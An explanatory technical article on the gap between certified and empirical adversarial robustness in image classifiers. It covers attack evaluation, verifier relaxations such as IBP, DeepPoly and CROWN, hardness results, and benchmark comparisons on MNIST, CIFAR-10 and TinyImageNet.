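# Why certified robustness lags behind empirical robustness in large neural networks

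## What certified and empirical accuracy measure, and how a certificate is computed

An image classifier takes the pixels of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Most modern image classifiers are neural networks, and an attacker can change the label a neural network returns by altering the picture so slightly that a person sees no difference. A picture altered in this way is an adversarial example. A network is robust at a picture if no small alteration of that picture changes the label.

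Empirical accuracy is the share of test images on which every attack tried against the network fails. Certified accuracy is the share for which a computer can prove that no attack could succeed. Certified accuracy is much lower, and the gap is largest for the largest networks. Several competing explanations for the gap all depend on how the two measures are defined and how the computer constructs the proof.

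Albarghouthi (2021) points out in the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* that nobody can state mathematically what it means to recognise a cat correctly, so nobody can prove that a network does it. Robustness only requires that the label stay the same under small changes to the input, which can be stated without defining a cat.

### Perturbation sets and four accuracies

For the purposes of proof, a classifier with C classes is a function f that turns an image x, written as a list of pixel values, into C scores. The label F(x) is the class with the highest score. The network alternates between two kinds of layer. An affine layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix and adds a constant vector. A ReLU ("rectified linear unit") layer then replaces every negative number with zero, so a neuron with input z outputs max(0, z). The graph of each score is therefore made of flat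 pieces joined at creases. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026), a set of lecture notes, gives the small example of a network with three hidden neurons, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂), that computes the larger of x₁ and x₂.

The perturbation set B(x₀, ε) contains every image within distance ε of the original image x₀, and ε is the perturbation radius. Distance is usually measured by the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. At ε = 8/255, an attacker may raise or lower every colour channel of every pixel independently by up to 8 levels on the 0–255 brightness scale. A network F is locally robust at x₀, whose true label is y₀, if F(x) = y₀ for every x in B(x₀, ε). This set contains too many images to check one at a time. MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels per image, and Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract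 Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, note that allowing just two values per pixel already gives 2⁷⁸⁴ images.

*Standard accuracy* is the share of unmodified test images that the network labels correctly. *True robust accuracy* is the share at which the network is locally robust, which is unknown for most large networks. *Empirical accuracy* is the share that the network still labels correctly under every attack tried so far. *Certified accuracy* is the share that the network labels correctly and at which a verifier, a program that constructs proofs, has proved the network locally robust.

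Their order comes from comparing which images each one counts. A certified image has a valid proof behind it, so the network really is robust there, and certified accuracy cannot exceed true robust accuracy. Where the network is robust, every attack fails, because an attack may only pick points from B(x₀, ε); so true robust accuracy cannot exceed empirical accuracy. And the original image lies in its own perturbation set, with a change of zero, so an image that the network already gets wrong counts as lost before any attack starts. Hence:

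certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ empirical accuracy ≤ standard accuracy

An undecided input is an image on which the attacks fail and the verifier finds no proof of robustness. Every certified image also survives every attack, so the undecided share equals empirical accuracy minus certified accuracy. Suppose 60 of 100 images survive attack and a verifier certifies 35. Then 25 are undecided, and the true robust accuracy could be anything from 35 to 60 percent. Much of the argument about the gap concerns these undecided images, where, according to the survey *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), either the network is not robust or the verifier is too loose to show that it is.

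The first inequality in the chain requires the proof to hold for the network as it runs on a computer, which rounds numbers. A proof that assumes exact real arithmetic can be wrong about the rounded computation. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018), in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, addressed this by having their verifier, DeepZ, round every lower bound down and every upper bound up. They noted that Fast-Lin, a competing verifier at the time, lacked this protection.

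### How attacks produce the empirical figure

Most attacks are based on projected gradient descent (PGD), a local search inside the perturbation set. The attacker starts at or near x₀ and computes how changing each pixel would affect the network's loss, a number that grows as the true class's score falls relative to the others. The attacker then takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss, clips any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value, and repeats this for a fixed number of steps. A badly chosen step size can make a weak network look strong, so AutoAttack sets the step size automatically. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), which presents a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, describes AutoAttack as four attacks run in sequence, each applied only to the images on which the earlier ones failed. The first is PGD with automatic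 step sizes on the cross-entropy loss (the ordinary training loss), and the second repeats that search on a loss built from differences between scores. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that reaches a chosen wrong class. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box method that needs no gradients.

Accuracy under attack, however strong the attack, is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because another attack may lower it. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the network that led the leaderboard in 2021 scored 66.58 percent under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255, and adding another attack lowered this to 66.56 percent. The small difference is reassuring, but the leaderboard excludes networks with zero gradients, random steps or an optimisation loop at run time, on which attacks tend to work poorly. Croce and colleagues report only upper bounds because, they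 argue, certificates often underestimate robustness by a lot, especially when the network was not trained for certification.

### What a certificate proves, and why exact proof is hard

A certificate is a statement about margins. For each wrong class y′, take the score of the true class minus the score of y′, and find the smallest value that this difference reaches anywhere in the perturbation set:

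M(y′) = minimum over x in B(x₀, ε) of f(x)_y₀ − f(x)_y′

If M(y′) is positive for all C − 1 wrong classes, the network predicts the true class everywhere in the set, so it is robust at x₀. An attack evaluates the margin at particular points in the set, so the lowest margin it finds is at or above the minimum, M(y′). A verifier computes a lower bound on M(y′). If that bound is 0.3 for every wrong class, the image is certified. If the attack finds a margin of −0.1 for any wrong class, the network is not robust at x₀. If the verifier's lowest bound is −0.4 and the lowest margin the attack finds is 0.2, the network's robustness at x₀ remains undecided.

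Finding M(y′) exactly would be easy without the ReLU layers, because a stack of affine layers is one affine function, and its minimum over a box is a short calculation. Each ReLU neuron is either on (it passes its input through) or off (it outputs zero). For any fixed on-off pattern, the network is affine on the part of the perturbation set that produces that pattern, and minimising the margin there is a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. Many neurons stay on or stay off because their input keeps one sign over the whole set. The rest, whose input can be negative or positive, are called unstable. With k unstable neurons, there can be up to 2ᵏ patterns to check.

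Even a cleverer algorithm almost certainly can't avoid the enumeration in the worst case. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether some allowed input leads to a given set of outputs. A robustness question has this form when the given outputs are those where a wrong class scores highest. A polynomial-time method for answering it would therefore give one for every problem in NP, and few computer scientists think one exists. Their proof, which repairs an earlier one by Katz and colleagues, encodes the 3-SAT problem in a network. In 3-SAT, the task is to find an assignment of true-or-false values that satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause has three variables, possibly negated. Each clause is represented by a fragment of the network that computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃), which is 1 if at least one of its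 three 0-or-1 inputs is 1, and 0 if none is. Other fragments negate a variable or force an input to be 0 or 1, and a last neuron adds up the clause outputs. The sum can reach the number of clauses only if the 3-SAT problem has a solution.

Exact verification remains hard even for simple networks. Sälzer and Lange showed that one hidden layer and one output are enough for hardness, and Croce and colleagues cite a similar result for the ℓp perturbation sets used in robustness research. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) gives a reduction for narrow networks that encodes the whole truth assignment in a single input number, using the base-4 digits 1 for true and 3 for false. Approximation does not help much either. Li and colleagues report that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time verifier can guarantee even a constant fraction of the radius that exact verification would certify. The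 problem becomes solvable in polynomial time if the number of ReLU neurons is capped, as Sälzer and Lange showed.

NP-hardness is a worst-case result. Trained networks need not resemble networks built to encode logic puzzles, and running times vary a great deal in practice. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, mention an exact solver that was fast on networks trained with verification in mind and much slower on ordinary ones. NP-hardness explains why no verifier handles every network, but it leaves open how much of the gap on a particular network is due to this hardness.

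Verifiers are either complete or incomplete. Given unlimited time, a complete verifier always either proves robustness or establishes that an adversarial example exists. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) reports that Reluplex, an early complete verifier, could take several hours on a single input to a network with 5 inputs, 5 outputs and 300 neurons. An incomplete verifier computes only a lower bound on each margin. It proves robustness if every bound is positive, but a negative bound leaves the question open. Incomplete verifiers are faster, and CROWN, introduced in the same paper, needed about a minute on one processor core for a network of more than 10,000 neurons.

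### Pushing a shape through the network

Most incomplete verifiers can be understood through abstract interpretation, a method first developed to prove properties of ordinary programs. The verifier encloses the perturbation set in a simple shape and computes, layer by layer, a new shape that contains every value the layer could produce. After the last layer, it checks whether the true class has the highest score at every point in the final shape. If it does, the network classifies every image in the perturbation set correctly, because the shape contains all their outputs. If it does not, the point where the check fails may be a real output, or it may be in the shape only because the enclosure is too loose.

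An abstract domain is the family of shapes in use, together with a rule for affine layers and a rule for ReLU. The ReLU rule can lose further precision only at unstable neurons, where the input x has a lower bound l < 0 and an upper bound u > 0. At all other neurons, the bounds determine whether the output y is x or zero.

Interval bound propagation (IBP) uses the simplest domain, the box, which consists of a lower and an upper bound for every neuron. To find the upper bound of an affine layer's output, the verifier multiplies each positive weight by its input's upper bound and each negative weight by its input's lower bound, then adds the products and the bias. It does the reverse for the lower bound. For a ReLU, it sets negative bounds to zero. IBP takes little compute, but it discards every relation between neurons. For example, if x lies in [−1, 1], interval arithmetic puts x − x in [−2,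 2], even though x − x is always 0.

A zonotope keeps some of those relations. The verifier writes each neuron as a centre plus multiples of noise symbols, α₀ + α₁e₁ + α₂e₂ + …, where each symbol ranges over [−1, 1] and different neurons can share symbols. In this form, x − x is exactly zero and affine layers lose no precision. At an unstable ReLU, the verifier encloses the function's graph between two parallel slanted lines and adds a new noise symbol for the width of the band. Singh and colleagues proved for DeepZ that the slope λ = u/(u − l) gives the band with the smallest area.

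DeepPoly, from *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, and CROWN drop the requirement that the two lines be parallel. Each output gets one upper line, y ≤ λ(x − l), and one lower line, y ≥ ax. Any slope a from 0 to 1 is valid, since ax is then at most zero for negative x and at most x for positive x. Both verifiers choose 0 or 1 for each neuron, whichever leaves the smaller area between the lines. To bound a neuron in an affine layer, they use back-substitution, which replaces the neurons in its formula with their upper or lower lines, depending on the sign of each weight, and continues backwards until only input pixels remain. Zhang and colleagues found that choosing the lower slope let CROWN certify radii up to 26 percent larger than Fast-Lin, which keeps the lines parallel.

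The triangle relaxation keeps both lower lines, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x, together with the upper line. The verifier encodes affine layers as exact equations and solves the whole system with a linear programming solver. Back-substitution would be impractical because, with two lower lines per neuron, the number of combinations doubles with each neuron substituted. Singh and colleagues therefore allowed DeepPoly only one lower line per neuron.

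### One neuron on [−1, 1]

For a neuron whose input can be anywhere in [−1, 1], the graph of the ReLU runs flat from (−1, 0) to (0, 0) and then rises to (1, 1). The graph has no area, so the area of a region enclosing it roughly measures how many false input-output pairs the region includes.

| Enclosure | Constraints on the output y | Area in general | Area on [−1, 1] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 0 ≤ y ≤ u | u(u − l) | 2 |
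| Zonotope | λx ≤ y ≤ λ(x − l) | −lu | 1 |
| One lower line (DeepPoly, CROWN) | ax ≤ y ≤ λ(x − l), with a = 0 or 1 | ½ · min(u, −l) · (u − l) | 1 |
| Triangle | max(0, x) ≤ y ≤ λ(x − l) | −½lu | 0.5 |

The box is a rectangle of width 2 and height 1, and it includes the pair x = −1, y = 1, although the ReLU's output at −1 is 0. For the zonotope, λ is ½, and the region is the band between y = x/2 and y = x/2 + ½. This excludes the pair (−1, 1) but includes negative outputs down to −½, which a ReLU never produces. DeepPoly with lower line 0 gives the region with corners (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). The lower line y = x would give the same area of 1, and in this tie DeepPoly uses slope 0 while CROWN uses slope 1. The triangle relaxation has corners (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 1).

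The zonotope and the one-lower-line region have equal areas only because the interval is symmetric. On [−1, 3], the zonotope has area 3, the one-lower-line region 2, the triangle 1.5, and the box 12.

The triangle is the smallest convex region that contains the bent graph of a single neuron. A convex set that contains two points also contains the segment between them, so any convex set that contains the graph must contain the triangle formed by its two endpoints and its bend. Salman and colleagues note that the triangle is optimal for the single neuron but not for the network, which limits every method that relaxes neurons one at a time.

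A toy network from the DeepPoly paper shows the difference. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each in [−1, 1]. The first layer computes s = x₁ + x₂ and d = x₁ − x₂, both in [−2, 2], and ReLUs turn them into p and q. Bounding the next layer requires an upper bound on p + q. The box gives 2 + 2 = 4. DeepPoly uses p ≤ s/2 + 1 and q ≤ d/2 + 1, so p + q ≤ x₁ + 2, which is at most 3. The triangle also gives 3 because it has the same upper line as DeepPoly. The true maximum is 2. The remaining error comes from relaxing p and q separately, although both depend on the same two inputs.

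The end of the same example shows why a certificate bounds the margin between outputs rather than each output separately. DeepPoly bounds one output to [1, 5.5] and the other to [0, 2]. These ranges overlap, so they don't prove that the first output is always larger. But the first output equals the second plus ReLU(p + q) plus 1. Back-substitution on the difference cancels the shared part and bounds the margin to [1, 4], which proves that the first output is always larger. The lower bound is exact, because the margin is 1 at x₁ = x₂ = 0.

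These errors accumulate over many layers, since a loose bound at one layer widens the range [l, u] at the next and can turn stable neurons into unstable ones. A larger radius has the same effect. On an MNIST network with 34,688 hidden neurons, Singh and colleagues used DeepZ to certify 97 percent of the test cases at ε = 0.1, 79 percent at 0.2 and 37 percent at 0.3. Some of that drop may be a real loss of robustness rather than a result of looser bounds, but one cannot distinguish the two without an attack on the same images.

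### Training, and the word "boosting"

The training method affects both measurements. In adversarial training, the developer attacks the network at every step and fits it to the altered images. An attack may miss the worst image in the set, so this minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss. In certified training, the developer computes bounds on the outputs, for example with IBP, and fits the network to the worst outputs those bounds allow, which makes the finished network easier to verify.

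The other option is to improve the verifier. *Boosting Robustness Certification of Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) combined fast enclosures of the kind described above with calls to linear and mixed integer linear programming solvers, which are slower and more precise. In this literature, "boosting" means sharpening a verifier's bounds with solver calls. It is unrelated to the ensemble-learning method of the same name, which combines many weak classifiers into a strong one.

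## How large the gap is, and how far the figures can be compared

Researchers measure empirical and certified accuracy on a few standard benchmarks, each pairing an image dataset with a perturbation radius. The gap is widest on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The best network keeps 73.71 percent accuracy under attack, while the best certified accuracy for a ReLU network is 35.84 percent, 37.87 points lower.

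The higher figure is from the RobustBench leaderboard in April 2026. The leading network, WideResNet-94-16, has 94 layers, each 16 times as wide as in a basic residual network, and its developers added 300 million synthetic images to the training data. The certified figure is from *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026). Its method, AD-CERT, trains a student network to imitate an adversarially trained teacher, while interval bounds keep the student easy to verify. Both networks use the CNN7 architecture, which has seven convolutional and linear layers. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) trains CNN7 networks with a related method, CC-DIST. The table also includes SortNet, whose architecture guarantees that no score changes by more than the input does.

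| Benchmark | Best empirical accuracy (%) | Network and source | Best certified accuracy (%) | Network and source | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | 98.97 | CNN7 teacher, Melis and colleagues | 98.53 | CNN7 with AD-CERT, Melis and colleagues | 0.44 |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 94.64 | CNN7 with AD-CERT, Melis and colleagues | 93.98 | CNN7 with AD-CERT, Melis and colleagues | 0.66 |
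| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 73.62 | CNN7 distilled without interval bounds, Melis and colleagues | 65.08 | CNN7 with AD-CERT, Melis and colleagues | 8.54 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 (ReLU) | 73.71 | WideResNet-94-16, RobustBench | 35.84 | CNN7 with AD-CERT, Melis and colleagues | 37.87 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 (any architecture) | 73.71 | WideResNet-94-16, RobustBench | 40.39 | SortNet, as listed by Melis and colleagues | 33.32 |
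| TinyImageNet, ε = 1/255 | 34.17 | CNN7 teacher, De Palma | 28.19 | CNN7 with AD-CERT, Melis and colleagues | 5.98 |

On MNIST the gap has almost closed. The other small gaps are less reassuring, because only the CIFAR-10 rows at 8/255 include an empirical result from a very large network. At 2/255 the best CNN7 scores 73.62 percent, slightly less than the WideResNet scores at 8/255. Every change allowed at 2/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so the WideResNet should score at least about 73.7 percent at 2/255, and possibly as much as its standard accuracy of 93.68 percent. The gap at 2/255 could therefore be as wide as 28.6 points.

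The same problem arises with TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes of 64 × 64 pixel images. De Palma trained an 18-layer residual network that reached 39.98 percent accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack, compared with 36.07 percent for the CNN7 teacher. Under AutoAttack, which is stronger, the CNN7 teacher's accuracy fell to 34.17 percent, the figure in the table. On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and images shrunk to the same size, De Palma certified an average of 14.12 percent at 1/255, while a CNN7 teacher scored 25.34 percent under AutoAttack.

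SortNet's 40.39 percent is probably not the current record for its type of network either, since De Palma mentions later work that improved on it with generated training images. The largest gain that the later work reported in any experiment was 3.95 points, according to Le and Cao (2026) in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*. Even if that gain applied here, the certified record would be 44.34 percent and the gap would still be about 29 points.

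### Where the 37.87 points are lost

Melis and colleagues ran AutoAttack on both the teacher and the student, so the gap can be split using their figures. Accuracy under attack falls from 73.71 percent for the WideResNet to 41.99 percent for the CNN7 teacher, a loss of 31.72 points. It falls another 5.30 points, to 36.69 percent, for the student. The verifier certifies 35.84 percent for the student, leaving only 0.85 points undecided.

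More than four fifths of the gap therefore lies between two adversarially trained networks, neither of which anyone trained to be verified. They differ in size, data and training recipe all at once. Other entries on RobustBench give a rough idea of what each is worth:

- **Size.** Three networks listed under *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) used the same 100 million synthetic images. The 18-layer one scored 58.50 percent and the 70-layer one 66.10, a difference of 7.60 points.
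- **Data.** A WideResNet-70-16 listed under *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training* (2020) scored 57.14 percent without extra data, and its counterpart with extra data scored 65.87, which is 8.73 points more.
- **Recipe.** A WideResNet-34-10 from 2018 scored 44.04 percent. By 2022 the same architecture had reached 57.81 without extra data, a gain of 13.77 points.

These comparisons start from different networks, so the gains can't simply be added up. But no single one of them comes near 31.72 points.

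Certification may be responsible for more than the remaining 6.15 points. If the need for a proof is what keeps researchers on seven-layer networks, then the loss from network size is also due to certification. The size of each loss also depends on the order of the steps. Suppose one goes from the WideResNet to the teacher as before, but then tries to certify the teacher itself. Melis and colleagues report the teacher's certified accuracy as about 0 percent, so this step loses all 41.99 points. Replacing the teacher with the student then recovers 35.84. The total is again 37.87, but the loss at the verification step is now 41.99 points instead of 0.85. This kind of split can't show whether the verifier or the training is responsible for the gap, because changing either one alters what the other can achieve.

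Even the 5.30-point gap between teacher and student depends on the teacher. Melis and colleagues tried four teachers at 8/255. With two of the other three, the student scored about 6 points lower than its teacher under AutoAttack. The fourth teacher scored only 35.93 percent, and its student scored about the same, at 35.95 percent.

The student's loss in standard accuracy is larger. It labels 53.69 percent of unmodified images correctly, compared with 73.55 percent for its teacher. Even a perfect verifier could not certify more than that share, which is 20 points below the WideResNet's accuracy under attack.

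### How firm the teacher's zero is

The figure of about 0 percent for the teacher comes from only ten images. Melis and colleagues ran their verifier on the first ten in the test set, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and it certified none of them. A verifier that could certify a quarter of all test images would still certify none of ten random ones about 6 percent of the time.

De Palma provides better evidence, from trying to certify an adversarially trained CNN7 on the first 500 test images of each benchmark, with up to 600 seconds per image. On CIFAR-10, the verifier certified 0.0 percent at 8/255 and 1.2 percent at 2/255, although these networks scored 41.62 and 73.26 percent under AutoAttack. The claim therefore holds up for CIFAR-10, where an adversarially trained network's robustness is undecided on nearly all the images that withstand attack.

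On TinyImageNet, by contrast, De Palma's teacher reached 17.4 percent certified accuracy, about half its accuracy under attack. Melis and colleagues report about 0 percent for their teacher, again from ten images, but a network with 17.4 percent certified accuracy would have no certified images in a random sample of ten about 15 percent of the time. The two teachers were also trained differently. De Palma's had a penalty on large weights ten times as strong as the one used at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, which may have made it easier to verify.

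Even a score on 500 images can be far from the score on the full set if they are the first 500 rather than a random sample. De Palma's certifiable student scored 32.6 percent on the first 500 TinyImageNet images and 27.88 percent on all 10,000. On the downscaled ImageNet, the corresponding student scored 5.6 percent on the first 500 and 13.96 percent on all 50,000.

### How much stays undecided after certified training

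The undecided share is much smaller for networks trained to be certifiable, but it varies with the benchmark and the method. Melis and colleagues also retrained CC-DIST in a controlled comparison, using the same teacher, training pipeline and verifier as AD-CERT. The table gives the undecided share in percentage points.

| Benchmark | AD-CERT, Melis and colleagues | CC-DIST, mean of six runs by De Palma | CC-DIST, retrained by Melis and colleagues |
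|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 3.31 | 6.19 | 10.17 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.85 | 1.35 | 1.14 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 2.95 | 4.69 | 9.09 |

The training settings explain much of why the benchmark with the widest overall gap has the smallest undecided share. Both methods mix an adversarial objective with interval bounds, and a weight between 0 and 1 sets how much the bounds count. Both use a weight of 0.5 at 8/255 but only 0.01 at 2/255. With the heavier weight, the verifier can decide almost every image, but the network is much less accurate.

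Melis and colleagues varied this weight on TinyImageNet from 0.05 down to 0.0005. Standard and empirical accuracy rose as the weight fell, while certified accuracy rose at first and then dropped steeply. The undecided share therefore depends partly on the developer's choice of weight, and a small share does not show that a network is robust on many images.

The two CC-DIST columns also show how much a certified figure depends on which laboratory produced it. At 2/255, accuracy under AutoAttack was almost the same in De Palma's runs (70.62 percent) and the retraining (69.97 percent), but certified accuracy was 64.43 percent in De Palma's runs and 59.80 percent in the retraining. Melis and colleagues attribute most of this difference to the teacher and acknowledge that further tuning of CC-DIST might shrink it, since they reused the settings chosen for AD-CERT. The verifiers also differed,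 with De Palma using OVAL for up to 600 seconds per image, while Melis and colleagues used α,β-CROWN and allowed its slowest stage 400 seconds.

### Empirical figures that fell under better attacks

A sceptic could argue that much of the 37.87-point gap comes from how researchers measure and report the two accuracies. For example, the empirical figure may be too high.

MeanSparse is the best recent example. It modifies the adversarially trained WideResNet-94-16 by adding an operation that sets small deviations in the network's internal features to zero. Under AutoAttack the modified network scored 75.28 percent, 1.57 points above the original, which would have put it first on the leaderboard. RobustBench now ranks it second at 73.10 percent, 0.61 points below the original, after an attack that replaces the added operation with a smoother one when computing gradients.

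Other entries fell further. A second MeanSparse network dropped from 72.08 to 68.94 percent. A network with a block based on differential equations dropped from 71.28 to 64.20 percent when the evaluators also tried adversarial images made for the network it was built on. One 2020 defence with an unusual activation function fell from 18.50 to 7.40 percent.

All of these networks have an added component or an unusual activation that can make gradients less useful to an attacker. Plain adversarially trained networks have held up much better. RobustBench lists eleven whose developers added a further attack to AutoAttack and found lower robust accuracy, and the largest drop was 0.13 points. The leading WideResNet, at 73.71 percent, is also a plain network. A new attack may still lower that figure considerably, but nothing in the results for similar networks suggests a fall of tens of points.

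### Certified figures that change with the random seed

Two networks with the same architecture, data and training settings still differ if they are trained with different random seeds, because the seed determines the initial weights and the order of the training images. Le and Cao tested how much the seed alone affects certified accuracy.

One study trained ten small four-layer residual networks on MNIST, each with a different seed, and stopped each one when it reached 99.4 percent test accuracy. It then ran α,β-CROWN on the first 100 test images for up to five minutes per image. The networks' standard accuracies had a standard deviation of only 0.057 points, but their certified accuracies at ε = 0.007 averaged 54.3 percent with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. For a second set of ten networks, trained to detect frost in photographs of Mars, the standard deviation of certified accuracy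 was between 4.9 and 11.8 points, depending on the radius.

Le and Cao compared these spreads with the gains claimed in eleven papers on certified robustness, none of which included confidence intervals. The largest claimed gain was 9.85 points. The MNIST spread is larger than this, and the difference is highly significant, while the difference for the Mars networks is not significant (p = 0.17). They concluded that the published improvements are "likely unconvincing".

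That conclusion goes too far for the benchmarks above. Le and Cao used ordinary training, without adversarial images or bounds, and nothing in it makes the ten networks equally easy to verify. They also chose radii at which certified accuracy was falling fast. The MNIST average dropped from 81.6 percent at ε = 0.006 to 22.3 percent at 0.008. At that rate, a standard deviation of 28.9 points corresponds to a shift of only about 0.001 in the radius a typical network can withstand, or a quarter of one brightness level.

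Certified training gives far more stable results. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Melis and colleagues trained three networks per method and found standard deviations of 0.15 points for AD-CERT, 0.32 for CC-DIST and 0.90 for MTL-IBP, an earlier method. De Palma's six CC-DIST runs had a 95 percent confidence interval of ±0.50 points at 8/255 and ±0.24 at 2/255. Seed variation of this size hardly matters for the 37.87-point gap between certified and empirical robustness, but it does matter for ranking methods, because AD-CERT's record of 35.84 percent is only 0.32 points above the best published CC-DIST result.

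Le and Cao also split their 100 inputs into two halves to test whether seeds that produced easier-to-certify networks on one half did so on the other. On MNIST, the correlation between the networks' scores on the two halves was at least 0.966, so some seeds do produce networks that are easier to certify on that dataset. On the Mars images, the correlation fell as low as 0.311, but the networks differed so little that 50 images may be too few to rank them.

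### Baselines that nobody had tuned properly

Certified training has many settings, such as the learning rate, the weight on the interval bounds and the radius used during training. A new method can look better than an old one because its developers tuned it more carefully. Mao, Balauca and Vechev tested this in 2025 with CTBench, a library that reimplements the main methods in one code base and tunes each by grid search.

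The tuning raised certified accuracy, but mostly by small amounts. On TinyImageNet, MTL-IBP reached 27.73 percent in CTBench, compared with 26.18 percent for the best network in the paper that introduced MTL-IBP and its close relatives. Certified accuracy therefore rose by 1.55 points, while standard accuracy fell from 38.71 to 35.97 percent. The corresponding gains in certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 were 0.63 points at 2/255 and 0.14 at 8/255.

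Tuning had a larger effect on how much progress the field appears to have made. Plain IBP training, introduced in 2018, certifies 35.28 percent at 8/255 with CTBench's tuning. AD-CERT improves on that by only 0.56 points, although it gains 5.18 points of standard accuracy. Progress at 2/255 has been greater, from 55.99 percent to 65.08 percent.

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, object to any comparison based on single configurations, because a developer can raise certified accuracy by giving up some standard accuracy, or the reverse. They argue that CTBench often favoured certified accuracy even when this markedly lowered standard accuracy. They would instead judge each method by its Pareto front, the set of configurations where neither accuracy can improve without lowering the other.

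Kaulen and colleagues found these fronts using Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the configurations tried so far and uses it to pick the next one. They searched over both general and method-specific training settings, ran the search with three seeds, and merged the results. Complete verification of every candidate would have taken too much computation, so the search relied on the certified accuracy from an incomplete verifier that needs less.

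For most methods, Kaulen and colleagues found configurations that beat the published ones on standard and certified accuracy at once, including for MTL-IBP and SABR on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. No method was best everywhere. SABR generally did better at high standard accuracy and MTL-IBP at high certified accuracy. The study concludes that recent progress is much smaller than the literature suggests, especially at larger radii. The CTBench figures for plain IBP at 8/255 support this conclusion.

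Poor tuning of the baselines makes certified accuracy look too low, but the common practice of tuning on the evaluation set makes it look too high. De Palma reports tuning directly on the evaluation sets, as in earlier work, so the settings partly fit the images that produce the reported score. Certified accuracy would probably be somewhat lower on fresh images, and the gap correspondingly wider.

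Even on generous assumptions, these effects would explain only 9.53 of the 37.87 points at 8/255, about a quarter. Suppose a new attack lowered the WideResNet's score by 7.08 points, as happened to the network with the differential-equation block, while better tuning added 1.55 points to the certified record, as on TinyImageNet, and a lucky seed added another 0.90. With the changes actually seen in plain adversarially trained networks and at this radius, the total is closer to one point.

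## The view that the relaxations are too loose

A common explanation for the gap is that verifiers are too imprecise. On this view, many undecided images are robust, and the verifier fails on them because its enclosure contains outputs that the network cannot produce. *Improving the Tightness of Convex Relaxation Bounds for Training Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Zhu, Ni and colleagues, 2020) states that convex relaxations "leave a large gap between certifiable and empirical robustness". *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) calls a verifier's failure to certify a robust network a false negative.

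One can test this view on networks small enough for an exact solver. If the view is right, the solver should prove most of the undecided images robust and find adversarial examples for only a few.

### How the error builds up

With interval arithmetic, an enclosure can quickly outgrow the true set of outputs. Suppose a network has two linear layers of 100 units each, without ReLUs, in which every weight is randomly +0.1 or −0.1, and each input can vary by up to r in either direction. Each first-layer unit sums 100 inputs scaled by 0.1 in magnitude, so it can vary by up to 100 × 0.1 × r = 10r in either direction. Interval arithmetic treats the first-layer units as independent, so its bound on the variation grows by another factor of 10 in the second layer, to 100r.

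The exact radius is about 8r. Two consecutive linear layers are equivalent to one whose weight matrix is the product of their weight matrices. Each entry of the product is a sum of 100 terms, all +0.01 or −0.01, and most of them cancel. The entries have an average absolute value of about 0.08, and each output depends on 100 entries, which gives 100 × 0.08 × r = 8r. The interval bound is therefore about 12 times too wide. Each further layer of this kind multiplies the interval bound by 10 but leaves the exact radius near 8r, so after five layers the bound is more than 10,000 times too wide.

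The error arises because no single input can push all the first-layer units to their extremes at once. One unit reaches its maximum when the input values with positive weights go up and the others go down, while the next reaches its maximum under a different pattern. Bounding each neuron individually amounts to assuming a separate worst-case perturbation for each, as Roth (2021) explains in *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification*.

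Linear bound propagation, the method behind Fast-Lin, CROWN and DeepPoly, avoids this error on affine layers. It multiplies the matrices together before taking any bounds, so it would find the 8r exactly. *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* (Tang, 2022) treats IBP and these methods as settings of one algorithm, in which the user chooses how many earlier layers to multiply through at each layer. Choosing zero at every layer gives IBP, and going back to the input at every layer gives CROWN or Fast-Lin.

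The error at unstable neurons remains, and it can still be large. Suppose ReLUs follow the first layer, and each one's input is 0 at the original image. Every input then ranges over [−10r, 10r], so all 100 neurons are unstable. Fast-Lin encloses each ReLU between the parallel lines y = x/2 and y = x/2 + 5r. The slope of ½ halves the earlier 8r to 4r. But each band also leaves an uncertainty of 2.5r in either direction, and Fast-Lin adds these up in the second layer as if they were independent, which contributes another 100 × 0.1 × 2.5r = 25r. The total is 29r, compared with 50r for interval arithmetic. By a standard estimate of how far a random matrix can stretch a vector, the true radius is at most about 12r.

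As Zhu and colleagues describe it, Fast-Lin in effect computes the worst case for a linear network whose attacker can alter the image and add a bounded perturbation at every unstable neuron. In the example, these extra perturbations account for 25r of the 29r. Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues (2021) warn in *PRIMA* that the error can grow exponentially with the number of layers.

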